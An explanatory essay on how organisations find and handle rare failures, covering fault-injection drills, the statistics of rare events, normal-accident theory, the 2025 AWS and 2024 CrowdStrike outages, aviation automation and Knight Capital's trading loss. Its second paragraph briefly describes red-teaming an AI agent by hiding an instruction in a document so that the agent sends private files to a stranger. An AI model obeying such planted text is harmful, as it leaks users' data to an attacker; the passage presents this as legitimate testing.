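Waiting for problems to appear is expensive, so engineers look for them through fault injection. They deliberately cause a failure, for example by cutting a network connection, and see whether the rest of the system copes. A failure drill does this across an organisation, so it also tests the staff and their procedures.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They might hide an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read, to see whether the agent follows it and sends private files to a stranger. Fault injection mostly imitates accidents, whereas a red team looks for the weakest point and tries something else if the first attack fails. The undercover testers at American airport checkpoints were red-teaming.

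Google has run a programme of drills called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the company published in Communications of the ACM, describes a technical team that designs the biggest tests, reviews those other teams propose, and causes the outages. Coordinators make sure the tests don't interfere with each other. Both groups staff a command centre that can stop a test if it goes wrong. One employee makes up a story to explain the disaster, which in one case was a zombie attack.

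Every test at Google needs a technical review and a plan for undoing it. A team that already knows its service won't survive can say so and skip the test, but this counts as a failure. Teams can't skip a test by saying that they would pass. Google also bars some experts and managers from helping, to find out whether anyone else knows what to do.

In one drill, the testers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View by shutting down a data centre. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the testers had also disconnected the headquarters. The shutdown also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their computers. Engineers in other offices were supposed to take over urgent repairs, but the system for redirecting alarms to them was down. A system for approving internal requests moved successfully to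 another site, but it couldn't be used because everyone with the authority to approve requests was in Mountain View.

Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people did, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40. In a simulated power cut, data centre staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel but didn't know where the emergency spending procedure was, so they found an employee willing to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

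Testing each part separately would probably have missed most of these problems. For example, the approval system worked and the approvers were competent, but they were in the wrong place. However, DiRT occupies hundreds of staff for several days and has caused real outages and lost revenue. Google doesn't estimate how many outages DiRT has prevented, so the evidence for its value is the faults it found.

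### Why it is hard to prove that a failure is rare

A single drill can prove that a failure is possible, but it takes a huge number of tests to prove that one is rare. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a clean record would be only 5% likely at that rate:

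(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. A thousand clean trials therefore show that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails. A million clean trials are not enough, because a system that fails on average once in a million trials would get through them 37% of the time.

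Software may run three million trials easily, but someone also has to decide whether each result is correct. At one minute per result, checking them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic checker is faster, but any failure it misses will be counted as a success.

The formula is also valid only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count of trials has to restart after every patch or new model. The formula doesn't apply to red-teaming, because attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. A thousand failed attacks therefore don't show that the next attacker has less than a 0.3% chance of success.

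Butler and Finelli considered much stricter requirements, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

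The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, which gives a failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 1% per hour. Programmers often make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could test the assumption of independence at the level of reliability that critical systems need, because this would take as long as testing the whole system.

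Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing could be feasible for a program that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target falls to about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, is closer to Butler and Finelli and considers the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

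Engineers can supplement tests with evidence about the design. They might pair a complicated main system with a backup simple enough to prove correct mathematically. Suppose tests show that the main system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and engineers put the chance that the backup contains any fault at one in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in ten million. Testing alone could not support a figure nearly that low, but the one in 1,000 is a judgement, not a measurement. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification leaves out a dangerous situation, both systems may handle it badly.

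Another response is to accept that some faults will get through and limit the harm they do. In a staged release, which Google calls canarying, engineers give a new version to a small share of users first. If a service with 2.5 million requests a day sends 1% of them to the new version, that version handles 25,000 requests a day. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would probably show up on the first day, after two or three failures instead of the 250 that a full release would cause. But it would take 120 days without a failure to show that the failure rate was below one in a million, and few companies would wait that long.

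Staged release works best when the harm is reversible and failures happen separately. It is much less useful for problems that appear only when many units need help at once. Waymo's agents had handled requests from its cars about dark traffic lights during smaller power cuts without being overwhelmed, so a trial with a few dozen cars would probably have gone well too.

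## Why can failures do more harm as they become rarer?

The harm failures do in a year is their number multiplied by the average harm from each. If a factory cuts its stoppages from 100 a year to 10 but each one lasts 20 times as long, it loses twice as much production as before. Rarer failures are not necessarily worse, but automation can make them worse in four ways. It may correct a growing fault until the fault is too big to correct. It may link parts whose small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. It may lead many organisations to depend on the same component. And when it works well for years, people may get rid of the manual methods they would need if it failed.

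The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, warned that new technology meant to remove frequent, minor failures can introduce rare, severe ones. Because severe failures seldom happen, an organisation may change its system several more times before the first one occurs, making it hard to tell which change caused it.

### Faults that automatic correction hides

Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so people see no trend until the process is beyond control.

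Suppose a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a steady level, with the inlet valve normally half open. A leak starts and grows each day. The controller offsets the growth by opening the valve another 1% of its range each day, so the level stays steady for 50 days. Then the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall and an alarm sounds. The operator now has a large leak and no spare flow to make up for it. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have noticed weeks earlier that it needed to open further every day.

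Bainbridge's remedy was to have the automatic system monitor for unusual movements as well as correct them. In this example, an alarm set at a valve position of 60% would have gone off after ten days. It would also go off whenever something harmless, such as a cold spell, pushed the valve that far, so an earlier warning means more false alarms.

She also disagreed with designers who wanted computers to deteriorate gradually under strain, as people do. Gradual deterioration is hard to notice, so she thought automatic systems should "fail obviously".

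### Failures that combine

In 1979, more than half of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article summarising his theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

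Perrow calls this a system accident and argues that two properties make a system prone to it. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't expect. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in one can upset the other, even though the two seem unrelated. The other property is tight coupling, which means that there is little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading between parts. In a tightly coupled process, the steps have to happen in a fixed order without delay, and people can use only the substitutes that designers planned for.

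| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | University |

Perrow argues that system accidents are inevitable only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam failure is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop, because dams are tightly coupled but not complex. Universities are complex, with many unexpected interactions, but their loose coupling lets someone stand in for an absent teacher and lets staff delay or reverse a bad decision. Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even though they may be very rare.

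Testing misses some harmful combinations of failures partly because there are so many possible combinations. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could fail together and 161,700 sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers can't test them all to find the harmful ones.

Perrow also describes a dilemma in supervising such a system. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the state of the whole system, but complex interactions require decisions by the operators closest to the equipment, who are more likely to work out what a strange set of small failures means. He doubts an organisation can do both at once.

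Cook goes further and claims that complex systems always contain hidden faults. Removing them all would cost too much, and before an accident it is hard to see which ones matter. The mix of faults also keeps changing as people replace equipment and reorganise the work. In his words, complex systems "run as broken systems", and they keep going because backups and people make up for the faults. An accident happens when several faults combine, so Cook rejects the idea of a single root cause.

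Cook's treatise is a list of 18 assertions with hardly any data. Its claim that every large system has faults is plausible, but if it is true, investigators will find faults after any accident, whether or not those faults contributed to it. Perrow similarly criticises investigators who blame two conditions at a plant without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

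### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services in Northern Virginia, its most popular region, rely on a database called DynamoDB. Programs connect to it by looking up its current network addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS has to keep hundreds of thousands of these DNS records up to date as equipment fails or joins the network, so it uses software to do this.

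AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how that software removed the database's addresses. One program regularly made a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, independently put the newest list into the directory, so that updates could continue if one location failed.

Late on 19 October, one of the three copies was unusually delayed. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again. Meanwhile, another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones, as its designers intended. Just then, the delayed copy reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new list with its old one. The other copy then deleted that old list, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and its records in a state in which none of the three copies could install another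 list, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

This is very close to what Perrow described. The trouble came from an unlikely coincidence of timing between programs that had worked well until then, and no equipment broke. AWS ran the extra copies for safety, but they also made the collision possible. With only one copy, though, any fault in its location would have stopped the updates. AWS kept the design but switched the automation off worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add protection against wrong lists.

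Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored all the addresses in just over two and a half hours. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because other systems did not recover when the database did.

The longest delay involved the computers that AWS rents out. A management program has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a kind of lease on it, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. During the outage, many leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Like the Waymo cars at San Francisco's dark junctions, the servers all needed attention at once. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers took until 5:28 a.m. to clear the problem by limiting new work and restarting parts of the program.

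By then there was a backlog of network settings, so some new machines started up without a working connection. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic between machines, began to fail even for working equipment, and the software took that equipment out of service while customers needed it. Engineers turned this protection off at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped.

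Some backups failed too. The website where customers report problems switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account details began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had prepared for the program to stop responding, but not for invalid responses. This illustrates why Bainbridge wanted systems to fail obviously. Some customers of an AWS data-analysis service could not log in anywhere in the world because the software in every region used a login service in Northern Virginia.

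InfoQ (2025) reported that the failure affected most of AWS's services in the region. It also stopped the messaging service Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, though they pay for the extra capacity all year.

### One component with many users

Signal's users depended on DynamoDB, though they had no dealings with AWS and may never have heard of the database. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables many units, or a system and its backup, at the same time. Companies have good reasons to accept this risk, since a large supplier can usually run a database more reliably than each customer could. Whether a shared database does less harm overall depends on how quickly people can repair it.

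Suppose 1,000 firms each have their own tool, which fails one day in 100. On an average day, ten firms are out of action. Repair crews can fix 20 tools a day, so they nearly always finish on the day of the failure, and the firms together lose about ten firm-days of work each day.

Now suppose that all the firms switch to one shared tool, which is ten times as reliable and fails only one day in 1,000. When it fails, it stops all 1,000 firms, and the crews have to visit each one. At 20 a day, this takes 50 days. A thousand firms lose the first day, 980 lose the second, 960 the third, and so on:

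1,000 + 980 + 960 + … + 20 = 25,500 firm-days

Spread over 1,000 days, that is 25.5 firm-days a day, about two and a half times the loss from the separate tools. With more repair crews, the result is very different:

| Firms repaired per day | Days to repair all 1,000 | Daily loss with separate tools | Daily loss with shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 10.5 |
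| 100 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Extra crews barely reduce the loss with separate tools, because 20 repairs a day were already enough. With the shared tool, extra crews reduce the loss from 25.5 firm-days a day to 1. The two arrangements have equal losses at just over 50 repairs a day, and beyond that the shared tool is better.

The example treats every lost day as equally harmful, which probably understates the harm from the shared tool. If ten hospitals out of 1,000 lose their computers, they can send patients to the others, but they can't do that if all 1,000 lose them at the same time.

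Keeping enough crews is also expensive. With the shared tool, crews that can repair 20 firms a day are idle about 95% of the time, and a manager could easily conclude that half as many would be enough. Halving the crews would save money every day for years, but at the next failure, repairs would take 100 days, and the average loss would rise to 50.5 firm-days a day.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

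CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Part of it works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything that happens but a fault can crash the whole machine. The company releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends files of rules for recognising the latest attacks. Before July 2024, it sent these files to all its customers at once, because they were data rather than program code and speed mattered.

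In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting a new kind of attack on Windows. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information for the rules to examine, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test rule had a wildcard in the twenty-first position, which accepted any value, so the program never looked for the missing one. The feature passed a stress test and automated tests with a fixed set of 12 cases. Four sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April had the same wildcard and worked normally.

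On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. A checking program approved them because it assumed that there would be 21 values. On customers' computers the list had no 21st value, so the software read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then, more than 8 million Windows computers were repeatedly restarting and crashing, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those already crashing, which people at first had to repair by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8 million computers would have taken 2 million hours, or a year's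 work for about 1,000 people. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows software was back online a week later.

The two outages are at opposite ends of the repair table. AWS could restore DynamoDB's addresses once, centrally, and most customers could connect again within 15 minutes. CrowdStrike corrected its file faster than AWS restored the addresses, but customers' staff still had to repair the affected computers one at a time. A buyer who compares suppliers only by how often they fail would miss this difference.

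CrowdStrike called its report a root cause analysis, but the report's six separate findings fit Cook's view better than the title does. The software lacked a check that would have stopped it reading past the end of the list. The tests didn't include a rule without the wildcard. The checking program was built on the same wrong assumption as the feature's definition, so two safeguards failed for the same reason.

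Staged release was probably the most important missing safeguard. The fault was rare in that CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier files without trouble, but the fifth was almost certain to crash any computer that used it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers first, it would probably have seen the crashes within minutes. It has since started releasing these files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them. Some customers therefore wait longer for protection against a new attack, but a delay of an hour seems minor compared with ten days of repairs.

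### Fallbacks that people stop maintaining

A company can survive the loss of a shared tool if its staff can still do the work another way, with paper forms, a second supplier or people who know the old method. All of these cost money every year, and they become harder to justify as failures become rarer. Suppose a fallback costs $10,000 a year and saves $100,000 each time the main system fails. If the system fails once a year, the fallback is worth keeping. If it fails once in 20 years, the company spends $200,000 for each $100,000 it saves, so it makes sense to drop the fallback.

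That calculation is wrong if a failure does more harm than it used to. Without the fallback, a failure that used to slow the company down may stop it completely. The company may also be counting on help from others that have made the same decision.

A backup that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the main system fails one day in 1,000, independently of the backup. If regular testing ensures that the backup is out of order only one day in 100, both will be down together about one day in 100,000. If nobody tests the backup and it is out of order half the time, both will be down about one day in 2,000. The company would see no difference in its daily work until the main system failed. Similarly, it might not notice that workers' manual skills had faded until they had to take over.

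Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described how the US Navy avoids this on aircraft carriers, where space is too tight for many spare departments. Units normally work below capacity so that the others can take over if one fails. For example, if three units each work at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can share its work and run at 90%. If an efficiency drive had pushed all three to 80%, the remaining two would need to run at 120%, and some work would not get done. The Navy also trains people in several jobs besides their own and keeps some simple methods in use alongside advanced equipment. Radar operators, for instance, write down data with grease pencils.

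### Can good organisation prevent these accidents?

Rochlin and colleagues studied aircraft carriers because they seemed to contradict Perrow. Flying from a ship is complicated, hurried and dangerous, many of the crew are barely out of school, and almost the whole crew is replaced within 40 months. Yet carriers have remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers found the same in air traffic control and at a Californian electricity company, and called all three high-reliability organisations.

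One example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a plane as it lands on an aircraft carrier. Before each landing, crews set the gear's four engines for the plane's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the plane's hook, and one that is too light can let the plane roll into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and up to a dozen people listen to the settings over the radio. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

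After a million trials without a failure, the failure rate was probably below about three in a million, if conditions stayed the same. But crews did not have to report mistakes they corrected in time, so nobody can tell from the record how many errors the checks caught. Veterans thought six or seven serious errors had occurred across the fleet in 20 years.

Rochlin and colleagues credit safe operations to constant training, open argument between ranks and a rule that even the most junior sailor on deck must stop operations if they see a danger. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. The researchers also saw one ship cut its preparation by two weeks to save money. The crew managed, but the risks were visibly higher.

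The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Groups within the military had protected their own interests, failed to learn from accidents and put production ahead of safety. But the weapons had never gone off by accident, and it is hard to say whether this was because of good defences or luck.

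Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but object to his sorting whole industries by these properties. He puts aircraft in his most dangerous group, though they have very few accidents, and leaves out mining, which has historically had many. Perrow could answer that most deaths in mining come from accidents with simple causes, which his theory doesn't cover. But that makes the theory hard to test, and he admitted that he may have judged some industries' complexity and coupling partly by how often they had accidents.

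Leveson and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how engineers design each system. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the connections between them and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Engineers could make other systems safer in the same way, or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one. These remedies reduce complexity, whereas a backup adds to it and may fail for the same reason as the main system. But looser coupling usually makes a system somewhat less efficient, which is one reason engineers don't always choose it.

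A system can be reliable without being safe. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander was descending when its legs unfolded and produced a brief signal, as its engineers expected. The programmers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early. Every part met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have saved the craft.

They object that the carrier research started with organisations that had good records and then looked for the reasons. Other organisations with the same habits may have had accidents. In peacetime, a carrier can also postpone flights in bad weather, its technology changes slowly, and safety rarely conflicts with its other aims. A software company under pressure to release new features has none of these advantages.

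A sailor's right to stop a landing on an aircraft carrier works because the plane can fly round and try again over an empty sea. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. An employer should therefore make sure that stopping a system is safe before giving every supervisor the power to stop it.

### Aviation's accident record

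Airliners are a good test of whether automation merely replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones, because they are complex, hard to stop and highly automated. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations and compares their fatal accidents, averaged over ten years.

| Generation | First in service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
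|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic engine power | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation, ground warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the plane within safe limits | 0.04 |

The figures for the third and fourth generations are for 2025, and those for the older jets are from their last years of widespread use. At the first generation's rate, the 35.2 million flights in 2025 would have led to about 86 fatal accidents, but Airbus counted three. It left out the Air India crash in June, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including it would hardly change the comparison.

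Automation explains only part of the improvement, because training, regulation and cooperation between crew members also got better over those decades, as Airbus acknowledges. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since its planes made 79% of the fourth generation's flights. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is fairer because both were flying in the same years, though older planes may belong to different airlines and use different airports. The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence that automation helped. Crashes in which pilots flew a working plane into the ground fell by 87% between the second generation and the third, which introduced better navigation and ground warnings. Crashes from loss of control fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, in which computers began to prevent stalls and other dangerous manoeuvres.

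The Air France plane that crashed in 2009 was a fourth-generation airliner, but it had lost its protection against stalling. A crew used to flying without that protection might have coped better, but planes without it crashed far more often. Although the automation made the emergency harder for the pilots, it prevented many more deaths than it caused.

The airline industry's accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, mostly because of two crashes (International Air Transport Association figures, reported in newmobility.news, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026). When a few events cause most of the harm, it takes many years of records to tell whether a system is becoming safer.

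Airlines also benefit from planes usually crashing one at a time, an advantage the customers of AWS and CrowdStrike lacked. If one airliner stalls over the Atlantic, the others keep flying, and engineers can check them for the same fault before it causes another accident. A faulty update can reach millions of computers before anyone can learn from the first crash.

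## How do people respond when an automated system fails?

When a failure reaches customers, staff often have to limit the harm before they understand the cause. Engineers divide incident response into stages. First, a person notices the problem or an alarm goes off (detection). Someone then declares an incident, so that colleagues treat it as an emergency and know who is in charge. Staff stop the harm from growing (containment), find the cause (diagnosis), and restore normal service and repair any damage (recovery). Afterwards, they review what happened to help prevent the next failure or handle it better. The stages often overlap, and staff may have to return to containment if the diagnosis was wrong.

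### Who does what

The on-call engineer answers alarms during a shift. In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise basing most alarms on what customers experience, such as failed requests, because an unusual reading inside a program may not affect anyone.

For problems too big for one person, Google's *Incident Response* describes roles adapted from a system that firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. The incident commander coordinates the work and assigns jobs. An operations lead works on the system, and a communications lead keeps customers and managers informed so that they don't interrupt the people making repairs. Whoever declares the incident usually becomes the commander and does every job they haven't assigned to someone else.

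One Thursday at 6:41 a.m., an alarm alerted an on-call engineer in London that customers of a Google hosting service could not set up new groups of computers. She declared an incident at 7:06 and became the incident commander, but for two hours the first few responders investigated separately, with little coordination. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined, and they still hadn't found the cause. She handed command to a more experienced engineer in Seattle, who assigned the other roles and called for experts. One of the experts noticed that a security program wasn't starting, and by 9:56 the team suspected a corrupted file from an outside supplier.

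Engineers spent an hour rebuilding software to fetch the file from somewhere else, then found a second place that needed the same change and had to start again. Meanwhile, a colleague discovered that the bad copy was in Google's own storage. Staff deleted it at 11:59, and the errors ended by 12:11. By then 41 people had taken part in the chat, which ran to 26,000 words.

Google concludes that a formal structure should have been in place from the start. It also says that managed incidents end sooner, but gives no figures. The expert who spotted the failing program arrived only after the new commander's call, which at least supports asking for help early.

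### Why containment often comes first

Diagnosis can take hours, and the harm may grow throughout. Google therefore tries to stop the effects first, using simple measures that work for many causes, such as undoing a recent update or directing customers away from a failing region. These measures, which the hosting service did not have ready, are quick but can cause disruption of their own.

Containing a problem can also make people think that it is over. On 22 May 2017, a developer noticed that a new version of the software for Google's smart speakers was fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. His colleagues blamed a known bug, raised the limit on requests to the servers, and resumed the release. When customers complained on 31 May, the team raised the limit again and the complaints stopped. The release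 reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. The team solved the problem on Sunday by raising the limit a third time, and found the real cause shortly afterwards.

Nobody had declared an incident. Each increase worked, but the first two also removed the symptoms that might have persuaded the team to keep looking for the cause. Keeping the release on hold until they found it would have been safer.

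### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and issued an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

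Knight's software split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, had been out of use since 2003 but was still on the servers. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

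In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg. Engineers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened. |
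| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw large holdings building up. |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff looked for the cause while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, and those began to misbehave as well. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders. |

The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of faulty trading.

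The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to prevent this. But Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Undoing a recent change is a standard way to contain a failure, so removing the new code was reasonable. The removal failed because customers' orders still carried the marker, which switched on Power Peg on servers without the new code. Trying the removal on one server first might have revealed this. Disconnecting the software from the market would have worked whatever the cause, though customers' orders would have gone unfilled. That decision is hard to make in a hurry, and Knight had no procedure for when staff should make it.

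The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight's holdings grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have halted trading almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

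### When nobody fully understands the system

Knight's engineers were wrong about what their own software would do. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* suggests that such mistakes are common even among experts. It describes a workshop in New York in March 2017, where researchers from Ohio State University led the discussion. Engineers from the online marketplace Etsy, the technology company IBM and the stock exchange IEX each presented a problem they had caught before it became a full outage.

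Engineers can't see software running, so they infer what it is doing from screens, logs and a mental model of how the system works. Each person's model is incomplete and goes out of date as colleagues change the system. David Woods, an Ohio State researcher, argues that the more complex a system becomes, the less accurate any one person's model of it will be.

In one of the workshop's cases, a server became so slow that even listing its files took minutes. The server and the network both seemed healthy. The company had installed a program that recorded every command engineers typed and sent the records to a logging system on other machines. That logging system was failing, so each command had to wait while the server tried to record it. The engineers were therefore adding to the problem by investigating it. They considered the logging system only late in the response, and shutting it down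 solved the problem.

In another case, engineers trying to set up one test server accidentally sent a faulty update to several hundred servers. The website kept running on a few servers that missed the update because their automatic updates were broken, a fault that an inspector would have flagged for repair the day before.

The engineers began with a quick, broad search for clues, then formed explanations and dropped them as evidence came in. They preferred simple typed commands to elaborate monitoring screens, which mostly show problems somebody expected. Each attempted repair also tested their understanding, but they knew acting on a guess could make things worse.

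Extra helpers are useful, but the people doing the repairs have to take time to tell them what has happened and what others have tried. If six experts join one at a time and each needs a ten-minute briefing, someone spends an hour explaining instead of investigating. A shared written record can reduce the time spent on briefings. Google's *Managing Incidents* calls keeping one the incident commander's most important responsibility.

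The workshop covered only three cases, which the companies chose and had handled successfully. It therefore can't show how often experts misunderstand their systems, or which habits separate good responses from bad ones. SNAFUcatchers assert that all such systems would stop within a year without engineers' constant work, but they offer no measurements to support this.

### Reserves for surprises

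Procedures help with failures that somebody has foreseen. For other failures, Woods argues that organisations need adaptive capacity, which means reserves of time, skill and attention. An experienced engineer with some free time can help with many problems, including ones nobody has thought of, while a spare server is a reserve against one known problem.

At the companies in the workshop, some people who weren't needed in a response kept themselves free in case something else failed. Some experts regularly check on a system they seldom have to repair, so they already know its recent history when it fails.

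These reserves are easy to cut, like idle repair crews and unused backups, because nobody notices the loss until the next unexpected failure. The idea also does little to help managers decide how much reserve to keep, and it could justify almost any amount of idle time. Failure drills are probably the best available test, provided the staff don't know the fault in advance and have no written procedure for it.

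### Reviews that avoid blame

After an incident, Google's staff write a "blameless" review, which assumes that everyone involved meant well. The main argument for this is that people who fear punishment may hide what they know, and then their colleagues can't fix the problem.

The technician who missed the eighth server was partly to blame for Knight's failure, but firing him would have left the firm with the same unused code, unread emails and disconnected limit.

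SNAFUcatchers distinguish blame (identifying a cause) from sanctions (penalties for a person). They observe that many reviews described as blameless are only free of sanctions. Companies also find small failures easy to forgive and expensive ones much harder. If that is right, staff may be least candid about the failures their employer most needs to understand.

The reviews studied concentrated on code and rarely examined staffing, deadlines or management decisions. After a big loss, a review could become a "stage play" that protected the organisation. Companies kept large collections of old reviews, but few people read them.

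Knight had missed an earlier chance to learn. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using weekend test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

The workshop participants all agreed that reviews improved their work, though they had helped run the reviews and had no comparison group. Avoiding punishment for honest mistakes seems sensible. But a review that also avoids saying who decided what may protect managers more than technicians, because a technician's missed server is easier to describe without naming anyone than a manager's decision to skip the second check.

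### Why average repair time can mislead

Many companies judge their incident response by mean time to recovery, the average time from the start of a failure to its repair. The figure is partly subjective because, as a speaker in a talk published by IT Revolution pointed out, people often have to decide when an incident began and ended.

Incidents also vary widely in length. If a company has nine 20-minute incidents and one ten-hour incident in one quarter, the average is 78 minutes. If the next quarter has only 20-minute incidents, the average falls by 74%, even though nobody has got better at repairs.

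Automation can instead raise the average. If software fixes the nine short incidents before anyone notices them, only the ten-hour one remains. Total downtime falls from 780 minutes to 600, but the average rises from 78 minutes to 600. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the software had made things much worse.

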